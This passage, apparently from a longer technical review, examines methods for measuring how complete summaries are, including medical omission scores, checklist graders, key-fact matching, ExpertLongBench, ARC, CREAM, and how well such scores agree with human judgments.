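The importance of a fact in a medical summary can depend on what is wrong with the patient. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) designed an omission score for the part of a clinical note that records the patient's own account and medical history. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation between doctor and patient and finds which ones the summary omits. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and uses them to grade the importance of each fact. The penalty is 1 point for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

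In one example, the summary of a conversation with Stephanie, a 49-year-old with fatigue and dizziness, omits five facts. It loses 1 point for leaving out her low hemoglobin, a likely cause of fatigue, and 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function. It loses 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathing trouble. The low hemoglobin accounts for more than half of the 1.8 points lost.

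Schumacher and colleagues point out that the Vermont trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. In the same way, a patient's love of iceberg lettuce is normally trivial, but it matters if the doctor suspects Listeria, a bacterium that can contaminate food. They therefore added a uniqueness score. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or contradict a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and each fact in a group of *n* scores 1/*n*. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation if one were missing. If lettuce is the only evidence for Listeria, it scores 1. The penalty for an omitted fact *f* is the larger of its importance *i* and its highest uniqueness score *u*, and the penalties are added up:

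$$\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{omissions}}\max\left(i_f,\;u_f^0,\ldots,u_f^k\right)$$

A summary that omits the lettuce therefore loses 1 point instead of 0.1. This keeps clues to unlikely diagnoses from being discounted, but only if those diagnoses are on GPT-4's list. If the list doesn't include Lyme disease, the trip to Vermont doesn't count as evidence for it.

Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4's importance grades 89.3% of the time. According to an appendix, the doctors could change GPT-4's answers, but saw them already filled in for every question except whether the summary included the fact. (The description of the pre-filled questions differs slightly in the instructions quoted there.) Some of the agreement may therefore come from doctors leaving reasonable-looking answers alone, so the figure is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same grades independently.

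Two models may disagree about which facts are important. Fox and colleagues had models grade details of medical consultations by how serious it would be to omit them. Two models grading without written criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.177, barely better than chance, while two using a written rubric had a kappa of 0.662. However, the first pair were successive versions from one model family and graded 171 items, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

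The rubric also changed the grades. One model family's grades with and without it agreed at a kappa of only 0.39, and the models graded omissions more severely when they had it. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings, 32 in total. They matched the existing grade on 25 and were never more than one grade away. The sample is small, but this is encouraging evidence that different graders can apply the same rules. Whoever wrote those rules, however, had already decided what counts as serious.

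*CARE* (2026), another medical system, has separate rules for each type of document. It defines the essential content of a scientific article as its aim, methods, main results and conclusion, and puts "granular numbers" in the lowest of three grades. For a hospital stay, the essentials include the reason for admission, the final diagnoses and the discharge plan. These are sensible defaults, but a pharmacist looking up an exact dose in an article would grade the numbers higher.

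### Do models and people consider the same facts important?

When a model lists the key facts, its judgment of what is important replaces a person's. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two. The researchers had 13 models summarize texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, on the assumption that a model with less space drops the least important information first. The texts were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers in computational linguistics and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts. For each type of text, the researchers compiled 10 to 21 typical questions, such as what treatment a trial tested, and measured how much of each answer remained in the summaries at each length. They also had 18 experts rate the importance of the questions from 1 to 5.

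Each model included much the same claims when it summarized the same text five times, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80. But the models' choices correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings. The correlation averaged 0.24 across models and was 0.35 for the best one, Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that selected text at random.

The models came closer to the experts when they rated the questions directly. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.53 with the experts', compared with 0.25 for its behavior as a summarizer. A model's ratings also correlated only weakly with what it included in its own summaries (0.33 on average). For example, the models rated a trial's statistical results 4.0 out of 5, but their summaries included so little about them that their behavior corresponded to a rating of 2.5. Three physicians all rated these results 5. This gives some reason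 to have a model list key facts separately, even if the same model wrote the summary, because the list may include facts that the summary left out.

The study covers models up to GPT-4o, and newer ones may match experts better. It also compares general types of information, while a key-fact list contains particular facts from one text. Still, it casts doubt on voting by several models, which can correct one model's mistake but not a preference they all share. In the study, larger and more recent models tended to make choices more like those of GPT-4o-mini, and models from different families often agreed about as well as models from the same family.

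The experts also disagreed with one another. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. When five experts rated how important it was for a summary to give an astrophysics paper's broader context, two rated it 1, two rated it 3 and one rated it 4, so no single list of key facts could satisfy them all. One of the experts who rated it 1 thought that experts would fill in the context themselves.

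### One right list, or one for each reader?

Researchers who compare summarizing systems need a fixed list of key facts to keep the scores comparable. They can also argue that many kinds of text have settled conventions about what matters. Almost any reader of a trial report wants to know the treatment and the result, and experts on meetings and trials agreed moderately well on which facts were important. Disagreements about single facts may matter less when researchers average scores over many texts, as the tau of 0.887 for system rankings suggests.

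Importance can be based on what people usually include in summaries. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, defines it as the probability that a clinician would include the information, which a model learns from past summaries. But if busy clinicians regularly leave out something important, the model will rate it as unimportant.

The case for many lists of key facts is stronger when someone has to act on a single summary. Whether the lettuce matters depends on the suspected disease, and no convention for clinical notes can settle that in advance. Min and colleagues concede that their categories ignore differences of purpose within a domain. One reader of a medical paper may want to know about treatments, and another how common the disease is. A fixed checklist for each type of document has the same limitation. The list should also depend on the permitted length, since a 20-word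 summary can't include as many facts as a 200-word one.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the list of important facts depends on the reader and the task as well as the text. NIST's assessors had a question to guide them, which ruled out most of what the documents contained. The graders in the clinical study followed written rules about harm. People with such guidance may still disagree about borderline facts, but they don't have to guess what the summary is for. When a model is told only to list the important facts, its list depends on an unstated assumption about that purpose, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell what the assumption was.

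For the bridge notice, a council accountant might need to know about the cracks, the cost and who pays. The summary contains all three facts, so it scores 100%. An ambulance dispatcher needs the closing date, the length of the closure and the six-minute delay. The summary contains only two of these, so it scores 67%, and it omits the fact that most affects the dispatcher's work. The eight-fact list combines these two readers' needs with those of bus passengers and objectors. The resulting score of 75% understates how complete the summary is for the accountant and overstates it for the dispatcher.

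## How do checklist graders differ from key-fact matching?

A checklist grader is a model that grades a text by answering specific questions about it or filling in a list of required items. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library for building such graders, defines a checklist as a set of yes/no questions about a text. Key-fact matching fits that definition because each key fact can be turned into a yes/no question, such as "Does the summary say that Alder Bridge will close on 3 June?" But many checklists contain questions about things other than key facts, and some don't measure completeness at all.

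Here is one invented item from each of the three main kinds of checklist, applied to the summary of the bridge notice:

| Kind of checklist | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General quality questions, the same for every summary | Are all the sentences grammatical? | Yes |
| A fixed list for one type of document, such as road-closure notices | How long will the road be closed? | Ten weeks |
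| Questions written for one source | Does the summary mention the six-minute ambulance delay? | No |

A fixed checklist and a checklist written for one source both list the information a summary should contain, so the share of items found in the summary measures its completeness. A checklist of general quality questions mostly splits a quality rating into smaller parts.

### CheckEval and other general checklists

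In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced ratings from 1 to 5 with yes/no questions. They wrote 15 questions for the four qualities in SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries also used to test G-Eval. GPT-4o added variations and more detailed versions, then removed redundant or off-topic questions. That left 113 questions, 26 of them about relevance. A judge model reads the article and the summary and answers the questions. The score is the share of "yes" answers.

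Only one of the five relevance questions that the researchers wrote themselves is directly about missing content: "Does the summary encapsulate all critical points of the source document?" The judge still has to decide which points are critical, as a holistic judge does. The other four include questions about whether the summary keeps to the main topic and uses the source's terminology. A summary could leave out the most important fact in the source and still get a "yes" on most of the five questions.

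CheckEval's results fit this reading. Its average Spearman correlation with human ratings across the four qualities was higher than G-Eval's for all 12 judge models. The best average was 0.55, with Mistral Large, compared with 0.52 for G-Eval. But most of the advantage came from coherence and fluency. On relevance, the quality closest to completeness, G-Eval did better with nine of the 12 models. With GPT-4 Turbo, for example, G-Eval's correlation was 0.51 and CheckEval's was 0.42.

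CheckEval made the judges agree more with one another. On relevance, Krippendorff's alpha among the 12 models was 0.76 with CheckEval and 0.08 with G-Eval. The yes/no format explains little of the difference, since converting G-Eval's ratings to two values raised its alpha across all four qualities only from 0.09 to 0.11. A developer who switches judge models will get steadier scores from CheckEval, but on relevance those scores are usually no closer to human ratings than G-Eval's.

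Three human annotators answered the checklist's relevance questions for 100 summaries and agreed with a kappa of 0.53. When Lee, Kim and colleagues added three large models to the group, kappa fell only to 0.49, so the models answered these questions about as consistently as people did. In a test with 20 summaries, scores from people's answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the original SummEval ratings, so even human answers to the checklist don't fully reproduce a human rating.

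Other general checklists have no question about omissions. *Do Large Language Models understand how to be judges?* (Donati, Savino and Torroni) uses a rubric that rates five qualities from 1 to 5. Its relevance criterion requires every sentence of the summary to focus on the article's core points. A summary consisting of one important sentence would meet it, so the criterion is closer to conciseness than to completeness. The models also applied the rubric poorly. On 50 summaries of Italian news articles, 17 of 24 models had an overall correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 with the one expert who rated them, and the best reached 0.28. The abstract reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 for criteria such as relevance, which is hard to reconcile with those overall figures.

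*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses a general checklist of 4 to 15 questions to decide whether a summary is factually consistent with the conversation it summarizes. The questions may not refer to the content of any particular conversation, and a summary passes only if every answer is "yes". So a summary with 14 "yes" answers out of 15 fails, whereas CheckEval would give it 93%.

### Questions written for each source or request

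*Check-Eval* (Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo, 2024) has a model read a source and write yes/no questions about its main concepts, leaving out minor details. It is a different method from CheckEval. For a passage on climate change, one question is whether the summary specifies that burning fossil fuels is a primary cause. These questions are key facts in question form, though the prompt doesn't limit how many the model writes.

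The method can also run in reverse, with the model writing questions from the text under test and looking for the answers in the reference. This shows how much of the text the reference supports. On 32 pairs of Portuguese legal documents, the relevance scores in both directions had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with experts' similarity ratings. However, the experts didn't rate whether one document was a complete summary of the other.

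On SummEval, Check-Eval's relevance scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for G-Eval. It is unclear whether the questions used for this result were specific to each article. Pereira and colleagues write that they generated the questions from the definition of relevance alone, but the prompt they identify as the one for SummEval includes the source article.

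TICK (Cook et al., 2024) generates a checklist of questions for each instruction a user gives a model. If the instruction is "Summarize this article in three sentences", the questions may cover length as well as content, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the summary is complete. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) notes that models also use TICK's checklists to improve their own answers, and that a related method, RocketEval, can weight the questions differently.

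*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared TICK's prompt with five other ways of generating checklists. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and eight models acted as judges. The texts they judged were answers to many kinds of request, so the results apply to summaries only indirectly.

No method was best throughout the two tests. In one, the judges chose the better answer in each of 885 pairs. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist, and three were most accurate with TICK's prompt. In the other, the judges rated 250 answers from 1 to 5, and half the judges agreed least with people when they used the simplest kind of checklist.

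Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same case varied. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when the judges compared pairs, but in none when they gave ratings. The human ratings were noisy, with a correlation between annotators of only 0.35 on the easier requests and 0.52 on the harder ones. Many checklist questions that correlated poorly with these ratings still resembled questions people had written, so a low correlation doesn't prove that a question is bad.

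### ExpertLongBench: fixed lists from experts

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, collected 1,050 samples of professional writing tasks, each with a list of items that the output should contain. Domain experts designed or validated the lists. Some of the tasks are summarization, and others involve describing a molecule or explaining a diagnosis. In this table, input length is in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the last column shows the best result among 11 models:

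| Task | Samples | Items on list | Average input | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case summary | 100 | 26 | 113,745 | 16.5% |
| Legal statement of facts | 100 | 41 | 187,302 | 7.9% |
| Explanation of how to synthesize a material | 50 | 6 | 199 | 22.1% |
| Evaluation of teaching | 100 | 7 | 277 | 56.9% |
| Educational feedback | 100 | 19 | 666 | 35.0% |
| Clinical note | 100 | 29 | 1,304 | 26.1% |
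| Molecule description | 100 | 6 | 112 | 36.1% |
| Protein description | 100 | 5 | 111 | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 100 | 11 | 1,335 | 46.0% |
| Summary of a company's environmental and social report | 100 | 27 | 69,297 | 50.8% |
| Cybersecurity risk description | 100 | 6 | 555 | 36.2% |

The list for legal case summaries took about 11 hours to develop with legal researchers. It includes the filing date, the remedy sought, the type of lawyers involved and, where they exist, related cases. The grading has three steps:

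1. GPT-4o reads the human reference and extracts everything relevant to each item, or writes "N/A" if it finds nothing.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, a cheaper open model, does the same for the output under test.
3. GPT-4o compares the two entries for each item, in both directions.

Recall is the share of items for which the output's entry contains everything in the reference's entry. Precision is the share for which the reference's entry contains everything in the output's. Suppose the reference says that the plaintiffs wanted an injunction and damages, and the output mentions only the injunction. This item counts toward precision but not recall. F1 combines the two:

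$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%, F1 is 40%. Recall is the part that corresponds to completeness.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average F1, at 26.8%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the worst, at 19.3%. These are models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Ruan and colleagues found that models could produce content for more than 67% of the items, but that much of it was inaccurate, so the low scores don't mean that the outputs left out three quarters of the required information. A grader that checked only whether the summary mentions a remedy would have given far higher scores than one that checks which remedy it is.

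The prompt for the summarizing models in the legal task didn't include the checklist, so a model could lose points for not guessing that lawyers want court opinions cited in a particular format. The researchers also chose cases whose human summaries covered the most checklist items, so these reference summaries fit the checklist better than lawyers' summaries usually would.

People checked the items GPT-4o extracted from the references for legal summaries and clinical notes, and found the extraction more than 90% faithful and complete. For the comparison step, Ruan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's agreement with Gemini 2.0 Flash on four tasks and got kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. This makes random errors unlikely, but it doesn't show that a lawyer would give the same verdicts. They also tested Qwen2.5-72B as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4o in this step. Its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88,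 but across the replacement judges, agreement was weakest on the two legal tasks, which have the longest inputs.

### ARC: facts grouped by their role in an argument

*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) combines fixed categories with facts from each source. The paper applies this method to court opinions in which annotators had labeled the sentences that state the legal issue, the court's reasons and its conclusion. GPT-4o splits each labeled sentence into small facts, and a judge model marks each fact as covered, missing or wrong in the summary. Marking wrong facts separately shows whether a low score comes from omissions or errors, which ExpertLongBench's F1 does not show.

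Let *R* be the set of important argument sentences, each with its role, and *F<sub>r</sub>* the set of facts in sentence *r*. For a summary *S*, δ(*f*, *S*) is 1 if the summary correctly covers fact *f* and 0 if the fact is missing or wrong. The score is an average of averages:

$$\text{ARC}(S)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\left(\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{f\in F_r}\delta(f,S)\right)$$

One of their examples is a case about a search warrant. The summary covers one of three facts in the sentence about the issue and one of three in the sentence about the reason. It covers both facts in the sentence about the conclusion, that the court found substantial compliance with the law and that it upheld the warrant. ARC gives it (1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 3, or 56%. FineSurE's formula would count four facts out of eight and give it 50%. ARC's score is higher because it weights each sentence equally, so a fact in a two-fact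 sentence counts for more than a fact in a three-fact sentence.

To validate the score, Elaraby and Litman used 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated from 1 to 4 for coverage of the important arguments. They dropped three on which the experts differed by more than one point, which raised the experts' kappa from 0.46 to 0.605. These are the correlations with the experts' average rating on the other 87:

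| Method | Kendall's tau | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.391 | 0.539 |
| FactScore, with GPT-4o | 0.405 | 0.549 |
| ARC, with GPT-4o | 0.465 | 0.593 |
| ARC, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.509 | 0.638 |

FactScore also splits text into facts. People had already chosen the important arguments, and all the methods compared the summary with that same set, which may be why even ROUGE-1 came fairly close. With only 87 summaries, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. ARC's more certain advantage is that a reader can see which arguments are missing.

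Elaraby and Litman then used ARC to score summaries by eight small open models. On 100 legal cases, with GPT-4o as the judge, the models averaged between 45% and 68%, while the human reference summaries averaged 99%.

### CREAM: ranking systems without a reference

Expert lists and labeled arguments are expensive, and companies that summarize their own meetings seldom have either. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*, first tried taking the key facts from transcripts. When GPT-4o scored GPT-3.5's summaries, completeness averaged 56% against facts from human summaries and 90% against facts from transcripts. The scores for GPT-4o's own summaries rose from 78% to 99%, which left little room to distinguish good summaries from better ones.

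Their method, CREAM, compares two summaries of the same meeting at a time. GPT-4o reads both summaries joined together and extracts up to 16 or 30 key facts. It then checks which of the facts each summary contains, and the results decide which system wins the comparison. CREAM turns the wins into a ranking with Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players:

$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K(S-E),\qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opponent}}-R_{\text{old}})/400}}$$

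*S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. *E* is the expected result based on the two current ratings, and *K* limits how far a rating can move. If *K* is 32 and both systems have a rating of 1,000, the winner gains 16 points. A system rated 1,000 that beats one rated 1,200 gains about 24, because it was expected to lose.

CREAM takes its key facts only from the two summaries it compares, so a fact that both omit can't be on the list. If two summaries of the bridge notice both leave out the ambulance delay, both can score 100%. Trivial details can also raise a summary's score. Gong and colleagues describe a case where CREAM rates a summary that includes casual chat but misses key decisions as more complete than one that focuses on the outcomes. CREAM can show which of two summaries contains more of their combined content, but not whether either contains the important facts.

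The validation of CREAM is weak. On QMSum, a collection of 232 long meetings, CREAM ranked GPT-4o first for completeness, GPT-4 second and GPT-3.5 third. Gong and colleagues report a perfect correlation because this matched a reference ranking based on key facts from human summaries. But with only three systems, a random ranking would match one time in six. GPT-4o also did the scoring for the reference ranking. The order of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is doubtful too. If the pairwise averages are read in the way that puts GPT-4o first, GPT-3.5 is slightly ahead of GPT-4, by 78.8% to 76.6% with up to 16 facts. CREAM's order is still possible because Elo counts wins rather than averages, but the two systems were nearly tied.

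### Unusual facts, partial credit and items that don't apply

A fixed checklist makes scores comparable across documents. Suppose a council checks every summary of a road-closure notice for seven items: the start date, the length, the reason, the diversion, the cost, who pays and the deadline for objections. After 200 notices, it can calculate how often its summarizer omits the deadline and fix the problem. With a separate list of key facts for each notice, it would first have to work out which facts on the 200 lists correspond.

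The Alder Bridge summary contains six of the seven items on the fixed list and scores 86%, up from 75% on the eight-fact list, because the fixed list omits the ambulance delay. Most closures don't delay ambulances, so someone writing a fixed list could easily leave that item off. Adding "any other serious consequences" would help only if the judge model identified the delay without being asked about it specifically. A list generated from the notice could include the delay, but only if the generating model identified it as important. For routine documents, it is probably better to start with a fixed list and add a few facts specific to each source. The council could report the fixed-list and source-specific scores separately, so that the fixed-list scores stayed comparable.

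Graders also need a rule for partial matches. If a reference names three remedies and the summary mentions two, ExpertLongBench's recall gives no credit for the item. SumAutoEval, a medical-note grader presented in *Evaluate Summarization in Fine-Granularity* (2024), gives half credit for a partial match and labels contradictions separately. ARC would split the item into three facts and give two-thirds credit. SumAutoEval's labels agreed well with human labels on 30 notes, with a kappa of 0.81. But it did worse than G-Eval on SummEval's relevance ratings until the researchers removed outliers.

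How a grader treats items that don't apply can change a score even more. If ten of the 26 items on the legal list don't apply to a case and a summary covers eight of the other 16, leaving out the ten gives 8/16, or 50%. Counting them as successes gives 18/26, or 69%, and counting them as failures gives 8/26, or 31%. When a grader works from a reference, "N/A" for related cases can mean either that there are none or that the reference's writer forgot to mention them. If the writer forgot, a strict comparison with "N/A" would count a summary's correct list of related cases as an error.

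## How well do the scores agree with human judgments of completeness?

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested FineSurE on REALSumm, the 2,500 news summaries in which crowd workers had marked each key fact as present or absent. FineSurE and G-Eval, the holistic judge, both ran on GPT-4. These are the correlations with the human completeness scores:

| Method | Individual summaries (Pearson) | Ranking of 25 systems (Spearman) |
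|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human key facts | 0.688 | 0.949 |
| FineSurE, machine key facts | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| G-Eval | 0.314 | 0.908 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variation in human scores that a linear fit to the judge's scores explains. For individual summaries, that share is 47% for FineSurE with human key facts, 33% for FineSurE with machine key facts, 23% for ROUGE-1 and 10% for G-Eval. Even FineSurE with human key facts leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, partly because the workers' marks are noisy.

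The drop from 0.688 to 0.571 is surprising because the people and the model took their key facts from the same reference summaries and differed mostly in how they divided the same few sentences.

The choice of judge model mattered even more. With human key facts, the correlation for individual summaries was 0.755 for Llama3-70B, 0.691 for GPT-4o, 0.509 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.093 for Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. Llama3-70B did better than GPT-4-turbo on individual summaries but slightly worse at ranking systems. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

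Conciseness scores agreed less well with human ones. FineSurE's correlation was 0.505 for individual summaries and 0.880 for ranking systems.

### Why a poor rater can rank systems well

G-Eval ranked the 25 systems nearly as well as FineSurE did, though its scores for individual summaries were far less accurate. Averaging explains much of this. Suppose that, apart from a difference of scale, a judge's score is the human score plus a random error. If *V* is the variance of the human scores and *N* is the variance of the errors, the correlation is:

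$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+N}}$$

A correlation of 0.314 means that the variance of the errors, *N*, is about nine times the variance of the individual human scores, *V*. But each system wrote 100 summaries, and averaging 100 independent errors divides their variance by 100, to about 0.09*V*. The systems' average human scores also vary less than the individual scores. If their variance is a fifth of *V*, the correlation between averages is √(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.09)), or 0.83, even though the individual ratings are no more accurate.

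Some errors don't affect how a judge ranks systems. If a judge rates every summary of a difficult article one point too low, its correlation with human scores falls for individual summaries, but the systems keep their order because they all summarized the same articles. Systems that are better in one way also tend to be better in others, so a rating of some other quality can put them in roughly the right order for completeness.

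Averaging improved ROUGE-1 very little, so its errors probably depend on the system. A system that paraphrases loses word matches in every summary, so averaging over 100 summaries doesn't remove the penalty.

With only 25 systems, the differences between the three best rankings could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for G-Eval's 0.908 runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.96, which includes FineSurE's 0.949. On this evidence, a developer who only wants to know which system is better could use either method.

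### A fairer comparison with G-Eval

G-Eval's figures in the table above are for its coherence rating, which measures how well a summary's sentences work together. A summary can be coherent and still leave out half of the key facts. For a fairer comparison, Song and colleagues tested two modified versions of G-Eval in an appendix. One asked for a completeness rating from 1 to 5. The other also asked for a completeness rating, but gave the model the human key facts instead of the article.

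| Method | Model reads the summary and | Individual summaries (Pearson) | Ranking of systems (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, coherence | the article | 0.314 | 0.908 |
| G-Eval, completeness | the article | 0.301 | 0.756 |
| G-Eval, completeness | the human key facts | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| FineSurE | the human key facts | 0.688 | 0.949 |

Asking the judge specifically about completeness made no difference to its agreement with humans on individual summaries and seems to have made its ranking worse. Giving it the key facts instead of the article raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.301 to 0.546, more than half of the way to FineSurE's 0.688.

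The rest of the gap comes from having the model judge each fact and a program count the verdicts. This gives FineSurE a built-in advantage, because the human scores are also counts of facts on that list. Counting also allows finer scores than a whole-number rating from 1 to 5, since a list of ten facts has eleven possible scores.

### Agreement on single facts

Song and colleagues also compared FineSurE's verdict on each fact with the REALSumm workers' combined verdict and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. Agreement among individual workers was 0.66. These similar figures don't show that the model matches facts as well as a person does, because the combined verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's marks.

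A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half the facts are present in the summary, and each worker marks a fact correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two workers then agree on 82% of the facts, for an alpha of about 0.64. The majority of three workers is right 97% of the time. A judge as accurate as one worker would agree with that majority on 88% of the facts, for an alpha of about 0.76. A judge with an alpha of 0.65 against the majority would be right only 84% of the time, compared with 90% for a single worker.

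An ambiguous fact can mislead several workers at once, so their mistakes aren't independent and the true difference is probably smaller. The human figure is also somewhat inflated because it leaves out the noisiest workers. A fair test would compare both the model and a new worker against the same majority verdict.

### Why did holistic judges do better on UniSumEval?

Lee and colleagues tested holistic judges on UniSumEval, which has 225 summaries in each of nine domains. GPT-4-turbo read each source and summary and gave ratings from 1 to 5, once with G-Eval's coherence prompt and once with a completeness prompt. The first two columns of figures are Pearson correlations with human completeness scores for individual summaries. The last shows how well the completeness ratings ranked the nine summarizing systems:

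| Domain | Coherence rating | Completeness rating | Ranking of systems (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| How-to texts | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Government reports | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Medical literature | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Science fiction | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Daily-life conversations | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Booking conversations | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Interviews | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
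| Meetings | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The completeness rating's correlation with human judgments was between 0.56 and 0.68 in eight of the nine domains. ROUGE-1's correlation was between −0.09 and 0.17 in five of the eight domains that had reference summaries, but for government reports it was 0.61, slightly higher than the judge's.

The correlation for news is 0.57 in UniSumEval but 0.301 in REALSumm. These results are hard to reconcile, because the two completeness prompts are almost identical and both collections take their news articles from CNN/DailyMail.

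The most likely reason is the source of the key facts. REALSumm's facts come from the highlights that accompany each article, and a judge that reads only the article has no access to them. UniSumEval's facts come from the article itself. GPT-4-turbo both proposed those facts and judged the summaries, so the list and the ratings reflect similar criteria for importance.

The summaries in UniSumEval may also have varied more than those in REALSumm. Its systems ranged from models with fewer than 700 million parameters to GPT-4-turbo, and its news summaries were between 19 and 420 words long. On news, the systems' average human scores for completeness ranged from 43% to 72%. In the formula above, a larger *V* raises the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. But for this to explain the whole gap, the standard deviation of the human scores in REALSumm would have to be less than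 half that in UniSumEval.

Better human marks can't be the reason, because agreement among annotators matching key facts to news summaries was slightly lower in UniSumEval (alpha of 0.61) than in REALSumm (0.66). To separate the other two explanations, someone could score one set of summaries against both kinds of list and compare each result with the same judge's ratings.

Neither explanation accounts for the low correlation of 0.32 on booking conversations. GPT-4-turbo also proposed those key facts, the systems' average completeness ranged from 27% to 76%, and the annotators' alpha was 0.69, above the average for the nine domains. The cause may be the content, since booking conversations are full of small details such as times, prices and reference numbers. If a summary says that a customer booked a train to Cambridge but omits the arrival time and the fare, a judge without a list of key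 facts may still consider it complete.

Results from MSumBench, which takes its booking conversations from the same collection, fit this explanation. GPT-4o's key-fact scores correlated at 0.90 with human scores on English booking conversations, its best result across the six domains. The comparison is indirect because the summaries, lists and judge models were different.

### MSumBench: four judges in two languages

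Min and colleagues tested four models from 2024 as judges on 1,200 English and 1,050 Chinese summaries. These are the Pearson correlations with human completeness scores for individual summaries:

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Qwen was the worst model in English but the best in Chinese. The annotators judged the Chinese summaries from English translations, which GPT-4o produced and native speakers checked. If a translation made a vague Chinese phrase more precise, the annotators could have marked a fact as present when a judge reading the original would not find it.

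One very weak system probably raised these correlations. The English summaries by mT5, an older multilingual model, contained only 3.8% of the key facts on average, while those by the best system contained 54.8%. mT5 alone accounts for 59% of the variance among the eight systems' English averages. Noticing that a summary contains almost none of the key facts is much easier than telling 50% from 55%, so the correlations might be lower on a set of summaries by modern models only.

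For each key fact, the annotators also saw a verdict and a short reason from Llama 3.1 70B, which may have influenced them. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79, compared with 0.58 in UniSumEval, where annotators matched facts without a model's verdict. Some of the difference may come from annotators accepting the same model verdicts.

Min and colleagues found that seeing a model's verdict can strongly influence annotators. Two experts rechecked a sample of UniSumEval's labels for factual errors, which annotators had assigned after seeing a model's verdict, and 95% of the wrong labels matched that verdict. In MSumBench, though, Llama was the third-best judge in English and tied for last in Chinese. It should have done better if annotators had simply copied its verdicts.

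GPT-4o's English correlation was 0.74 across all domains, lower than in any single domain, where it ranged from 0.75 for medical literature to 0.90 for booking. This can happen when a judge is more lenient in some domains than in others. The same judge's score of 60% may therefore reflect different levels of completeness in a meeting summary and a news summary.

An appendix compares FineSurE with G-Eval in each domain, but the table contains errors, as G-Eval's English results for completeness are identical to its results for faithfulness. The Chinese results, averaged over GPT-4o and Claude, don't have this problem. There, FineSurE correlated better with human judgments than G-Eval did in all six domains, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 compared with 0.40 to 0.71. This supports the finding from REALSumm, though the errors elsewhere in the table make it weaker evidence.

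### Do models favor their own summaries?

Companies often use the same model to write summaries and to check them. Min and colleagues looked for bias by having four models score one another's summaries and their own. They averaged faithfulness, completeness and conciseness into one score, and then calculated:

$$\text{bias}=\text{model's score for its own summaries}-\text{other models' average score for them}$$

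Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other models did, but Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower, so a model doesn't always favor its own summaries. Because the scores average completeness with other measures, they don't show how much of the difference was in completeness.

This measure can confuse a judge's bias toward its own summaries with general leniency. Suppose Claude gives every system's summaries five points more than the other judges do. The formula then gives a bias of +5, though Claude treats its own summaries like everyone else's. A strict judge would likewise appear to underrate its own summaries. A better measure would subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and the other judges' scores on summaries the judge didn't write. Comparing each model's scores with the human ones would also help, since the other judges can be wrong too.

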